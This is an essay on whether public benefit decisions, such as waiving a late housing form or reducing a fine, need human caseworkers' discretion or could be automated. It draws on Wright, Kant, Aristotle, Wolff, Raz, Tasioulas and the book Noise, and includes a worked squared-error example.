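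The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright applies this division to machines in *Rightful Machines* (2022). Wright argues that engineers who want machines to act morally should start with duties of right, which others may enforce, and leave aside duties of virtue, which people dispute in particular cases. Duties of right are more precise, so following them should take "considerably less moral judgment". For example, it is easier to say what a statute requires of someone at the scene of a car accident than what the general duty to help others requires on a given day.

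The proposal also avoids the problem of whether machines can be free, because duties of right require only outward conformity, whatever the motive. Wright argues that a machine that can't freely choose its principles can at best imitate ethical action. Installing controls to make a future machine ethical would violate its freedom if it could choose its own principles.

Wright adds that public law takes priority over private moral judgement when people dispute their rights. In Wright's example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. The bystander may think it ethical to push him, but public law already forbids sacrificing him to save others. If two legal duties conflict, as when a trolley driver must kill either one person or five, a legislature or court has to resolve the conflict, and jurisdictions may resolve it differently.

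Wright mainly discusses machines that have to obey the law, such as self-driving cars, while the late-form system applies the law to other people, but the argument carries over easily. If the claimant is entitled to the benefit, the agency does right by paying it, and that entitlement doesn't depend on anyone's motive. Carla might grant the waiver from a sense of duty and the computer without any motive, but the claimant receives what the law requires either way. This is a serious problem for any attempt to base a claimant's legal right to a human decision on the moral worth of a caseworker's motives.

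A Kantian defender of discretion can argue better from Wright's reasons for thinking that legal duties are precise. A contract requires outward signs, such as an offer and an acceptance, that a machine can check for. But the phrase "good cause" brings a disputed moral standard into the law, so the claim that legal duties take less moral judgement is weakest for the rules that give officials discretion. Wright could answer that legislators should then make the rule more precise. Until they do, the agency still has to decide what to do about the claimant's form, which is 41 days late.

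The defender can also use Wright's requirement that public authorities resolve conflicts openly. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright argues that a logic for legal machines should expose conflicts between obligations rather than work around them, so that someone can qualify the obligations. If the agency's past caseworkers disagreed about people nursing siblings, a system trained on their decisions would blend their positions, though no legislature or court had chosen between them. Wright accepts that engineers might use machine learning to make a system conform to the law, but this system would be settling a question that, on Wright's account, belongs to a public authority. An agency could meet the objection by asking a tribunal to rule on siblings and retraining the system accordingly. The objection would then give no reason to have a person decide the next sibling's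 case.

### Equity in Kant and Aristotle

An official can apply a rule correctly and still reach an unjust result. This problem is separate from the regress, which concerns how to apply a rule at all. If the form is clearly late and the housing rule has no good-cause clause, the claimant can appeal only to equity, the idea that justice sometimes requires more than the strict law gives.

Kant took such appeals seriously but thought that courts could not hear them. In one of his examples, a servant agrees to a year's wages and is paid in a currency that has lost much of its value. The servant has a real complaint, which Kant distinguishes from a request for kindness. But the contract said nothing about the value of money, so a judge has no definite basis for awarding more. In another example, a business partner who has worked harder and lost more than the others asks for more than an equal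 share. Again, a judge couldn't say how much more. Kant called equity a "dumb goddess", meaning a mute one. He concluded that a court of equity would involve a contradiction, and that people can take such grievances only to a "court of conscience".

This seems to rule out discretion to depart from a rule, and perhaps even a clause like "good cause", since Kant says that judges can't rule on vague conditions. He wrote that the science of right aims at "mathematical exactness", while ethics has to leave some room for exceptions. In support of "good cause", the defender can point out that Kant named judges among the people who need a talent for applying rules, so he can't have thought that exact principles make judgement unnecessary. The servant's contract also contained no term about depreciation, whereas "good cause" gives an official a term to interpret, even if a vague one.

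For the rule without a clause, the defender has to rely on Kant's exception, which lets a judge listen to equity where the judge's own rights are at stake. Kant's example is the Crown, which may compensate people for losses they suffered in its service even if they had accepted the risk. The housing deadline is similar in some ways because it protects the state's records and money, so a state that excuses a late form gives up something of its own. A benefits office may therefore be one of the few places where Kant would allow equity, unlike a court deciding between a landlord and a tenant.

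The exception is still narrow. Carla is not the Crown, and the money isn't hers to give away, so she would still need a hardship clause. If the housing budget is fixed, excusing one claimant may leave less for another, and then the state is being generous at someone else's expense. Kant also doesn't require a person to consider each request. The defender might point out that a computer has no conscience and so can't be a court of conscience. But legislators could consult their own consciences, write a general scheme of relief for carers, and leave the payments to software. (Equity in Kant's sense differs from mercy, which some writers use as a separate argument against machine judges.)

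Aristotle gave equity a much larger place. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he calls it a kind of justice that corrects the law where its generality makes it fail. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is always correct. Legislators rightly choose what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When an exceptional case arises, the right response is to supply what they would have said if they had been present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

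On Aristotle's view, an official who excused the claimant would be completing the legislators' work. Kant would reply that the claimant can't be sure of anything if officials may depart from the rule whenever they think the legislators would have approved. Aristotle's standard limits this danger because it depends on what the legislators would have said, not on what the official prefers. If the legislators debated an exception for carers and voted it down, Carla can't claim to be filling a gap they overlooked.

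But that standard also makes it harder to argue that the official must be human. What the legislators would have said about a dying brother is partly a factual question, and a language model could read their debates as well as Carla could. Aristotle does describe equity as a trait of character, and says that an equitable person tends to take less than their share even when the law is on their side. Someone might hope to meet such a person at the housing office, and might think better of the state for employing them. But the claimant objects to the flat 30-day rule because it makes no exception for people in their position, and a system that made the exception would remove that objection.

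## Whether officials have a duty to judge for themselves

Suppose the housing agency keeps Carla at her desk but changes her job. The system returns a decision on each late form, and she has about a minute to sign it before the next one appears. One morning she signs the refusal for the claimant who was nursing a dying brother. She had no time to read the note, and she doesn't know whether she would have made the same decision herself.

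Many people would feel uneasy in her position. An argument from the official's moral autonomy tries to show that they would be right to:

1. A morally autonomous person must take responsibility for what she does.
2. Taking responsibility for an action includes working out whether it is right.
3. An official who acts on an output she has not assessed has not worked this out.
4. So she has abandoned her responsibility.
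5. An agency should not require its officials to abandon their responsibility.
6. So officials need room to judge the cases they sign.

This argument doesn't depend on how often the system makes mistakes. Even if the refusal was correct, Carla signed it without knowing that it was. The performance argument is only about results, so it is not an answer to this one.

But the argument covers only officials who act. If the agency automates the whole process, Carla signs nothing and abandons nothing, so the agency could meet premise 5 by taking her name off the letter. The manager who bought the system would still have to answer for that choice, but could assess the system by testing it on a few thousand old files. The argument shows at most that officials shouldn't sign what they haven't judged, which doesn't yet establish that the agency needs officials who judge.

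### Wolff's strong version

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff defended the first two premises in their strictest form. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, the first chapter of *In Defense of Anarchism*, Wolff (1970) argues that people are responsible for their actions because they can choose them. Because they can also reason about their choices, he says, they have a continuing obligation to find out what they ought to do by gaining knowledge, examining their motives, predicting outcomes and criticising principles. They can meet this obligation and still get the answer wrong, as long as they have tried.

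A responsible person can learn about morality from others only by following their arguments and seeing that they work, as one mathematician learns from another, and not by taking their word, as people believe an explorer's reports of places they have never seen.

Wolff defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, and obedience as doing what someone says because they say it. An autonomous person never obeys in this sense. She might do what the captain of a sinking ship says, because confusion over the lifeboats would kill people. But she would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and everyone was following them. Wolff concludes that nobody has a moral obligation to do something just because the law commands it. People who obey anyway forfeit their autonomy, though they remain responsible for what they do.

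Wolff was writing about citizens and states, but his argument applies to any command. If he is right, Carla is wrong to sign whatever the system returns. She is also wrong to follow a supervisor's instruction or a tribunal's ruling because of where it came from, or to enforce the 30-day deadline because the legislature enacted it. Caseworkers followed instructions, rulings and laws for these reasons long before the agency used computers, so Wolff's objection also applies to Carla's old job. Meeting it would require every official to decide whether the deadline deserves enforcing, which few defenders of discretion want.

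Wolff could reply that a conscientious official may follow a statute for reasons of her own, like the passenger on the ship. Claimants plan around published rules, and Carla might conclude that they would be harmed if each caseworker set a different deadline. This makes Wolff's position more practical, but Carla can reason about the system in the same way. If she has seen good evidence that it decides better than she does, she may conclude that she ought to sign its decisions. She would still be using her own judgment, but to assess the system rather than the claimant's case.

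Wolff also admits that it is sometimes reasonable to give up autonomy, as when a patient agrees to whatever treatment a doctor prescribes. Carla's case differs because someone else suffers for her mistakes. If anything, that gives her more reason than the patient to follow the better judge.

### Raz's reply

Joseph Raz thought that an autonomous person could accept authority. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), revisits what he called the service conception, on which authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. It has three main claims:

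- **Dependence:** an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- **Normal justification:** an authority is normally legitimate for someone who would follow those reasons better by accepting its directives than by relying on her own judgement.
- **Pre-emption:** a directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons. She doesn't add it to the scale as one more consideration.

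Some arithmetic supports pre-emption, although it sounds the most objectionable. Suppose, as before, that a panel of senior adjudicators agrees with the system in 95 cases out of 100 and with caseworkers like Carla in 88. If Carla overrules the system whenever she disagrees with it, every final decision is the one she would have made alone, and the panel agrees with only 88. She can improve on 95 only if she can tell when she is right and the system is wrong.

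Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, points out that Raz doesn't dispute the moral importance Wolff gives to autonomy. Raz argues only that authority is compatible with autonomy. Gur thinks some tension remains even if Raz succeeds, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Carla would still use her reason to decide whether to trust the system, but no longer to assess the claimant's note.

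Raz's account leaves an official some room to judge. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he notes that authority can vary from person to person, so a government's rules on drug safety may not bind an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, if Carla spent ten years as a carer, her judgement of how nursing a dying man affects someone's paperwork may be more reliable than the system's output. Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds several whole numbers and one decimal fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see the error, however small, whereas an error of several thousand may stay hidden until someone redoes the sum. An official could watch for clear mistakes, such as a refusal for lateness when the form arrived on time, without reconsidering each case.

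Raz also requires that the matter be one where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. People may reasonably want to choose their own friends even if an adviser would choose better ones. This condition doesn't protect Carla's discretion, because she isn't choosing how to live her own life. The benefit pays the claimant's rent, and the claimant has little reason to prefer Carla's independence to a correct decision.

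### Whether the reply covers a machine

*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr 2019), a set of slides, relates Raz's claims to the use of AI in government. It first distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A system that scores late forms has theoretical authority at most. If it is reliable, its output gives Carla a reason to believe that the claimant lacked good cause. Her duty to sign comes from the agency, which told her to follow the output. Similarly, a nurse who gives a drug when a thermometer passes 39 degrees is following the hospital's protocol, so the thermometer doesn't need a right to command.

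This also helps with an objection to Raz. *The Role of Authority* argues that being able to play an authority's role isn't enough to have authority. A retired judge next door to the housing office might decide late forms better than anyone inside it, but Carla has no duty to follow the judge's instructions. Other critics, whom Raz answers in the 2006 article, think political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. A computer system has no such bond with anyone. But the agency has legal authority over Carla, and perhaps the bond too, since it answers to an elected legislature. The critics would have to show that a legitimate agency may not direct its officials to rely on this kind of tool.

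The dependence claim causes more difficulty. Carla's decision should depend on whether the claimant could fairly have been expected to send the form on time. A trained system might reach the right results by, for example, favoring people who enclose long letters, because past caseworkers granted them more waivers. Carla would still decide more cases correctly by following it, at least until claimants learned to write long letters. But its outputs wouldn't be based on the reasons that make a waiver right. Raz's normal justification would therefore support following such a system, but his account of how authorities ought to reach their directives would count against it.

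### Moral deference

Raz's reply is easiest to accept when the better judge knows more facts. Carla can rely on the post room for the date a form arrived, and nobody would criticize her for it. Relying on someone else to judge what is right seems different, and philosophers disagree about why.

*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) reviews this dispute, beginning with an example from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. She asks a usually reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking any further. Many people find something lacking in Eleanor, even if the friend is right. They don't object to taking moral advice and then thinking it over, or to children learning morality from adults. By that standard, Carla could use an advisory score as long as she also considered the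 note, but the objection would apply if she treated the score as settling the matter.

Hills's explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of how moral reasons support a conclusion. As Gudmunsen notes, someone who accepts on trust that eating meat is wrong might fail to see that eating chicken is wrong too. If Carla learns only that the system refused this claimant, she can't work out what to do about a claimant who nursed a foster mother. That would be a serious defect if she had to decide the next case. But if the system will decide that case too, and decide it correctly, Carla's lack of understanding leaves no claimant worse off. Hills also values understanding for its own sake, because it lets people do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Carla may value it too, but it is harder to see why claimants should accept more wrong refusals so that she can have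 it.

Other explanations appeal to the person's character. Gudmunsen describes Andreas Mogensen's view that people who defer are inauthentic because their moral beliefs no longer express who they are. This may be a good objection to how Eleanor runs her life, but it is a weak one to how Carla does her job, since a claimant's rent shouldn't depend on who the caseworker is.

Sarah McGrath's explanation is more useful to a defender of discretion. On Gudmunsen's account, McGrath thinks moral deference is problematic because it is so hard to identify someone whose moral judgement is better than one's own. People can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but they have no similar record of which waivers were deserved. The housing agency can only compare its system with other people's judgements, such as those of the senior panel. So somebody has to make moral judgements before anyone can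 know that the system is trustworthy. If Carla has seen no evidence that it is, Raz's argument gives her no reason to defer beyond whatever reason she has to trust the agency. If the panel has checked the system and shown her the results, McGrath's worry largely disappears.

In 2014, the philosopher David Enoch defended moral deference on the grounds that people whose actions might wrong others should reduce that risk, sometimes by following a more reliable judge. He argues that people who insist on their own judgement in such cases expose others to greater danger for the sake of their own moral achievement. Enoch accepts that a person who defers may lack something worth having. His argument fits officials especially well, because nearly all the harm from their mistakes falls on someone else.

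### What officials and citizens might lose

Two articles from 2026 argue that officials lose something when they hand over their decisions, even if the results are good. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons focus on social dignity, the standing people have because of their roles. They distinguish it from intrinsic dignity, which every human being has and no technology can reduce. A judge's standing depends on factors such as independence, conduct and courtroom ritual, but Tamez and Symons stress the judge's role in giving reasons. A judge who passes along an opaque risk score has no reasons to give, and one who rejects the score may look defensive or irrational if the rest of the court system relies on it.

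They would let judges use AI tools that explain their outputs, much as judges use clerks, but would leave the final decision to the judge. They doubt that software could replace what they call collegial pushback, because a judge feels pressure to think again when a respected colleague disagrees but can easily ignore a suggestion on a screen.

Tamez and Symons consider the objection that lowering judges' status might be justified if fewer people go to prison and sentences are fairer. They answer that the tools don't yet bring enough benefit to justify this loss of status, and that the tools rely on noisy data or tie judges to one philosophy of sentencing. This answer depends on how well the tools perform, so it doesn't apply if a system decides as well as judges do. They also argue that when judges lose standing, society loses part of what makes people accept the law. That could be true however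 accurate the system is, but it depends on how the public would react, which they don't test. It also applies less to Carla, since few people accept a housing decision out of respect for the caseworker's position.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka fears that citizens and officials who leave high-stakes decisions to AI will lose the sense that they are responsible for their society, along with the abilities they need to shape it. Susienka borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies break down when people feel shut out and stop believing that their contribution matters.

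Susienka's best example is that applying a law keeps people thinking about whether it is a good one. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on a particular person may begin to doubt the sentencing rules. If Carla refuses her tenth carer in a month, she may start to wonder why the agency gives carers only 30 days. An automated system could produce the same ten refusals without anyone having that thought. The agency could prompt some of the same doubt by publishing how many carers it refuses, but a figure in an annual report may not trouble anyone as much as the tenth refusal would trouble Carla.

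Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, such as when the alternative is a long delay, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer it. The article offers little direct evidence that officials or citizens become detached as it predicts. The prediction seems more plausible for someone like Carla, who used to make these decisions every day, than for citizens who have never decided a benefit claim.

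### Relief from tragic choices

Susienka thinks that somebody ought to feel the weight of a life-changing decision. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people are sometimes better off without that weight. Danaher calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two dying patients will fail the other, and may feel guilty for years despite having done nothing wrong.

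Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or pass it to someone else. Passing it on is common and often sensible. Danaher gives an example based on Raz's theory, in which two farmers who can't agree on a fair way to divide a field ask an arbitrator to do it. But the person who takes over may bear the burden instead. Social media companies spare their users from disturbing posts by paying moderators to look at them, and many of the moderators suffer for it. Danaher assumes that present-day machines don't suffer, so people can pass tragic choices to them with less harm. But this leaves a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for how the machine resolved the conflict.

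One objection is that whoever hands over the choice remains responsible for the result. Danaher discusses a version from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who asks why hospital managers should escape responsibility by having a machine divide a budget if they would be responsible for dividing it themselves. Danaher replies that they are responsible for the decision to delegate, which may be blameless, and that nobody should carry so much blame for a tragic choice. Companies and governments might also call a choice tragic to avoid answering for it. Danaher therefore wants open discussion before anyone delegates, and would delegate only to reliable systems that take account of the competing obligations. Danaher also warns that people who delegate too often may lose their ability to make moral decisions.

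The late form doesn't force a tragic choice on Carla, because if nursing the brother was good cause, she can grant the waiver without failing anyone. But suppose she also runs a hardship fund with enough money left for only one of two families facing eviction. Danaher's argument applies here, and it weakens the claim that officials always need to bear the weight of their decisions. Carla's distress wouldn't house the second family, but it might lead her to tell her managers that the fund is too small. A machine would feel no distress and would put no such pressure on them. Whether Carla should keep the choice depends partly on whether her managers listen to her, since her distress achieves very little if they keep ignoring her complaints.

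### An office held for the public

A more general objection to the argument from the official's autonomy is that public offices don't exist for the benefit of the people who hold them. Legislators created the housing benefit to keep people housed. If Carla's judgement leads to more wrong refusals than the system would, she can't ask claimants to lose their homes so that she can exercise her moral capacities. A hospital lets trainees operate even when a senior surgeon would do it better, but it can justify this to patients because they will need surgeons in the future. A defender of discretion similarly needs to show what the public gains when officials judge for themselves.

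Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, offer reasons of this kind, although they begin from a view of officials that Wolff would have rejected. The sociologist Max Weber thought an ideal civil servant carries out an order as if it agreed with their own convictions. Schmitz and Bryson describe this as part of a bargain in which officials put their office before their personal morality and in return have secure jobs and carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The bargain works only if responsibility passes up a chain of people to someone voters can remove.

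AI can break the chain by creating what they call an ethics sink, where people treat a machine as the responsible party and so fail to notice that no person is. This happens when Carla tells the claimant that "the system decided" and her manager says the same. Schmitz and Bryson think that agencies can prevent it by meeting three requirements:

1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
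2. Make sure that people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Introduce AI only where it doesn't impair the bureaucracy's legitimacy, which comes from carrying out the legislature's will faithfully, or its stewardship, which means keeping the state stable over the long term.

The first requirement rules out Carla's one-minute signature. Schmitz and Bryson say that the people who answer for decisions must have real discretion as well as something to lose. An official who can only take the blame is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Under the second requirement, somebody has to form a view about good cause to check whether a refusal was appropriate. They don't need to understand the system's inner workings, since they can compare its inputs with its outputs. Both requirements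 give some officials room to judge, though a senior official who checks samples and has the power to change or stop the system might satisfy them without Carla.

Stewardship provides a stronger reason to keep many officials. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Some question instructions, and a few become whistle-blowers. Suppose a new government secretly orders the agency to refuse all carers, whatever the law says. The order would have to pass through hundreds of caseworkers, any of whom might object or call a journalist, whereas a handful of developers could carry it out in an afternoon if the system were fully automated. The system's past accuracy would not protect carers, because the agency measured it under different instructions.

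This reason for discretion withstands the objection about public office, because it treats officials' moral judgement as a safeguard for everyone else. But it relies on officials to refuse when it matters. Gur quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who wrote that the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority is the "disappearance of a sense of responsibility". In Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting, because an experimenter told them to continue. Signing one output a minute would accustom caseworkers to going along. An agency that wanted them to be a safeguard would have to give them practice in questioning decisions and protect the ones who did.

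## Cases with more than one defensible answer

If a case has several acceptable results, an official can choose among them without making a mistake. Claimants can fairly object when an official exercises moral judgement at their expense, but that objection assumes that the official makes more mistakes than the system would.

Suppose the housing agency fines tenants who are late to report a pay rise. The standard fine is £1,000, and the rules let an official reduce it "in view of the tenant's circumstances". One tenant reported three months late. She had just started working nights and has two small children, but the agency had already warned her once. A large reduction would leave more money for the children, but a small one would be fairer to tenants who reported on time and would do more to deter others. Sensible officials could settle on different figures, and perhaps no single figure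 is right.

### Tasioulas's argument

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks that cases of this kind can give us a reason to keep human decision-makers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions involve several values that are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them.
2. In such a decision some options are worse than others, but several may be left over, none of them worse than the rest. Tasioulas calls these options "rationally eligible".
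3. People who choose among eligible options express and develop their tastes and characters.
4. This is a valuable form of autonomy, and they lose it if an automated process chooses for them.
5. So there may be good reason to leave such decisions to humans.

Tasioulas's example is choosing an occupation. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but it doesn't follow that one profession is best for them, all things considered.

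Unlike complaints about errors, this argument avoids the performance argument. An official and a system could give the tenant different reductions and both be right. Even if the system were right every time, step 4 would still give a reason to prefer the official.

People who choose an occupation have to live with it, whereas the official who sets a fine doesn't pay it. Van Oosterum (2025), in *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar argument about hiring, that it is valuable for people to choose their own colleagues even if an algorithm would pick better ones. That is plausible because they will work with those colleagues for years. The tenant has no comparable reason to want her fine to reflect an official's character. If anyone's preferences should shape the fine, hers should. If a 15 per cent reduction with a year to pay and a 25 per cent reduction with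 a month to pay are both eligible, the agency could let her choose between them.

Tasioulas doesn't claim that the argument settles the matter for public decisions, and says that autonomy has to be balanced against consistency there. (Tasioulas also argues from reciprocity between citizens, which would count in favour of human judges even if every case had one correct answer.)

### The small-improvement test

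Options that are only hard to compare are easily mistaken for incommensurable ones. To tell incommensurable options from equal ones, philosophers ask whether a small improvement to either option would make it the better one, as it should if the two are equal.

An official may think hard about whether to reduce what a tenant owes by 15 or 25 per cent and find neither option better. Giving the tenant an extra week to pay would slightly improve the 15 per cent option. If the original options were equal, the improved one would now be better than the 25 per cent option. If it isn't, the original options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom*.

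The test has a weakness, because an official who doesn't prefer the improved option may only be unsure which option is best. If two large jars of coins look about equally full, adding a coin to one won't show which holds more, though one of them might well hold more. People could settle that by counting the coins, but it is hard to think of any further fact about the tenant that would reveal exactly how much deterrence her children's winter clothes are worth. Incommensurability is therefore a reasonable diagnosis here, though not a proven one. If the diagnosis is wrong, and there is a best reduction that nobody can identify, then officials who disagree can't all be right.

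### The case against noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that organisations badly underestimate how much their decisions depend on who makes them. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* explains the idea with teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bullseye, while a noisy team's shots land all over the target.

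An organisation can measure its noise without knowing the correct answer, by giving the same realistic case to employees who do the same job and comparing their answers. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, cites an example from *Noise* of an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent in such an exercise. They actually differed by about 55 per cent. Public decisions can vary much more. Van Oosterum repeats an example from the book in which one judge admitted 88 per cent of asylum seekers and another 5 per cent.

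To show why noise matters as much as bias, the book uses a standard equation from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Error is the gap between a decision and the right answer. Squaring errors stops those in opposite directions from cancelling out, and makes one error of 10 points count as much as four errors of 5. Bias is the gap between the average decision and the right answer. Noise is the spread of the decisions around their average, measured as the standard deviation.

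The equation holds because each official's error is the sum of two parts: the difference between the official's figure and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the right answer. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The officials' differences from the average add up to zero, so the products cancel when we average over the group, leaving only the two squares.

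### Five officials and a system

Suppose five officials receive the tenant's file and reduce her fine by 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent respectively. An automated system always reduces it by 24 per cent on these facts. The table scores the officials and the system in two ways. The third column gives the scores if 20 per cent is the only right answer. The last column gives them if anything from 15 to 25 per cent is eligible, with error measured from the nearest eligible figure.

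| Who decides | Reduction (%) | Squared error if only 20 is right | Squared error if 15 to 25 is eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| Official B | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Official C | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Official D | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Official E | 30 | 100 | 25 |
| Average of the officials' scores | | 50 | 10 |
| System | 24 | 16 | 0 |

If 20 is right, the officials have no bias, because their average is exactly 20. Their whole error of 50 is noise. The system has no noise and a bias of 4, so it scores 16. It beats the officials even though it never gives the right figure and Official C does, because tenants can't choose to have Official C. (If all five officials judged every file and the agency used their average, they would score 0 and beat the system, but the agency would be paying five people to do one person's job.)

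If Tasioulas is right about the range, 40 of the officials' 50 points were wrongly counted as error, and the system's lead shrinks from 34 points to 10. Some lead remains because A and E are outside the range, so incommensurability is no defence for them.

Accepting a range of answers also helps the system. When only 20 was right, a system that always gave the same figure needed one from 13 to 27 to beat these officials. With the range, any figure from 12 to 28 is enough. Incommensurability makes the task easier for both officials and the system, so a defender of discretion can't assume that it favours people.

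The agency could deal with A and E by forbidding reductions below 15 or above 25 per cent. The officials and the system would then both score 0. But two tenants with identical files could still pay £850 and £750, depending on which official handled each case. We can't use the equation to decide whether that matters, because it only measures distance from an acceptable answer.

### Whether the differences reflect values

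Tasioulas defends an official's choice because it expresses how that official weighs the values at stake. If Official A is stricter on the mornings after a football defeat, the added strictness doesn't express such a weighing, even if the decision is within the range of defensible answers.

Sunstein described three kinds of noise at *Algorithms Eliminate Noise (and That Is Very Good)* (2020), an event at Oxford's Institute of Ethics in AI that Tasioulas chaired. Level noise arises because some officials are stricter than others in general. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as mood or weather. Pattern noise arises when officials are strict about different things, as when one judge is hard on car theft and another on financial crime. The philosopher Ruth Chang replied that a good judge setting bail might care about much more than the risk of flight or crime, including the defendant's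 safety on the streets. Sunstein answered that researchers had looked carefully at bail decisions and found "zero evidence" that such concerns explained why judges differed.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to defend existing variation among bail judges. But Sunstein also said that pattern noise is the largest of these sources, and a lasting tendency to treat financial crime harshly could well come from a judge's values. An agency could find out more by giving each official the same file twice, a few months apart. Differences between officials that appeared both times would at least be the officials' own, while Tasioulas's argument would give no reason to protect the rest.

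### Whether an agency needs different kinds of official

Another defence of variation concerns the agency as a whole. Vredenburgh fears that indifferent AI systems will make an agency's outlook too uniform, and objects to treating these systems as neutral instruments or as a kind of policymaker. Schmitz and Bryson explain that the idea of the indifferent official comes from Bernardo Zacka. His other types of front-line official include caregivers, who prioritise the needs of the person in front of them, and enforcers, who look out for people abusing the system.

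An indifferent system can still be lenient. One that takes 24 per cent off the fine is more generous than three of the five officials. But a caregiver might also notice that the tenant qualifies for help with childcare and tell her so, and an enforcer might notice that her employer has been misreporting wages. The average reduction doesn't measure what an office loses when nobody does either.

Schmitz and Bryson distinguish Zacka's argument for discretion, which depends on officials being different from one another, from the older argument that no set of instructions can cover every case. Better information processing could weaken the older argument, because a capable system might handle cases that its designers never listed, but it wouldn't weaken Zacka's. Schmitz and Bryson also qualify Vredenburgh's view in two ways. Calling the systems indifferent may be too kind, since they could favour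 the companies that supply them. Picturing many identical machines replacing many different people is also misleading, because there may be no separate machines to count. The agency has fewer people, and so less capacity to cope with a crisis or resist an extreme policy.

These are good reasons for an agency to employ people with different outlooks, but weaker reasons for letting each of them set fines alone. In Van Oosterum's hiring example, two interviewers assess the same candidate. One notices that the candidate is efficient and the other that the candidate is hard to work with, and they choose better because they talk to each other. Officials A and E never discuss the tenant's file, so each tenant gets the outlook of only one official.

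The agency could have the caregiver and the enforcer discuss difficult files, or argue about what the standard reduction should be. Sunstein warns that groups tend to become more extreme through discussion than their members were at the start, so it would help to have each official write down a figure first. Either way, the agency can keep its mix of officials without making a tenant's fine depend on which official she gets.

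Variation might also help an agency learn. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Noise*, the book considers the objection that noise can help societies embrace new values. If some officials start giving larger reductions to parents who work nights, others may come to see the reason for it. A uniform system would have given no official the chance to try it. Still, an agency could learn which reductions work by running a trial and telling people about it, which seems fairer than leaving the decision to whoever is on duty.

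### Treating like cases alike

A tenant who pays £850 may meet one who pays £750 and ask what she did to deserve the extra £100. She did nothing to deserve it. She pays more because the official who decided her case cares more about deterrence than the other tenant's official does.

Van Oosterum gives two kinds of reason for treating like cases alike. Doing so has practical benefits, such as making unexplained differences easy to challenge. It also expresses respect for equality, which the philosopher Bernard Williams took to require a general reason for every difference in how people are treated. A fact about the official isn't such a reason, because it has nothing to do with either tenant.

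At the Oxford event, Tasioulas asked whether variation inside the eligible range might be acceptable, even welcome, as part of a human encounter between judge and defendant. Sunstein replied that if one person gets five years and another gets three, with no difference between them, "it's a scandal". A range narrows the differences, but each defendant's sentence still depends on chance, and nobody agreed to that. Chang answered that luck is part of human life and that she would rather live in "the messier world", provided the range is narrow.

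Chang also questioned whether we can call two cases alike without first making a moral judgement about which differences count. A parent who refuses a teenager a late night out during a pandemic, but allows one three weeks later when infections have fallen, isn't inconsistent. Chang is right, and agencies should be careful about calling two real tenants alike. But this doesn't explain why the five officials differed, because they all had the same file. Sunstein made the same reply about the studies behind *Noise*.

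The defender might point to schools, which draw lots because they don't have enough places to treat all applicants equally well. The housing agency doesn't have that justification, since it could give both tenants 20 per cent. Sunstein was open to lotteries for university admission but not for fines.

Other considerations can outweigh consistency. Sunstein agreed with Chang that if judges are too harsh before lunch and more lenient afterwards, the variation might be better than harshness all day. A rule that gave everyone convicted of a crime five years would be free of noise but often wrong. But neither point helps the defender within the eligible range, because making the reductions equal wouldn't make any of them wrong. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein later described noise as "unjustified variability". Although each of the two fines is justifiable, the difference between them is much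 harder to justify.

### Choosing once for everyone

If every reduction from 15 to 25 per cent is eligible, legislators could choose 20 for every tenant in this position, which would make the decisions consistent without lowering their quality. People would still have made the choice, so even the autonomy that Tasioulas values would survive, though legislators would exercise it instead of officials. A computer could then apply the figure.

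The United States tried something like this with criminal sentences. Under a 1984 law, judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its earlier level, and that judges were happier. Their happiness doesn't show that the mandatory guidelines were unjust, and two defendants with the same record might reasonably prefer them.

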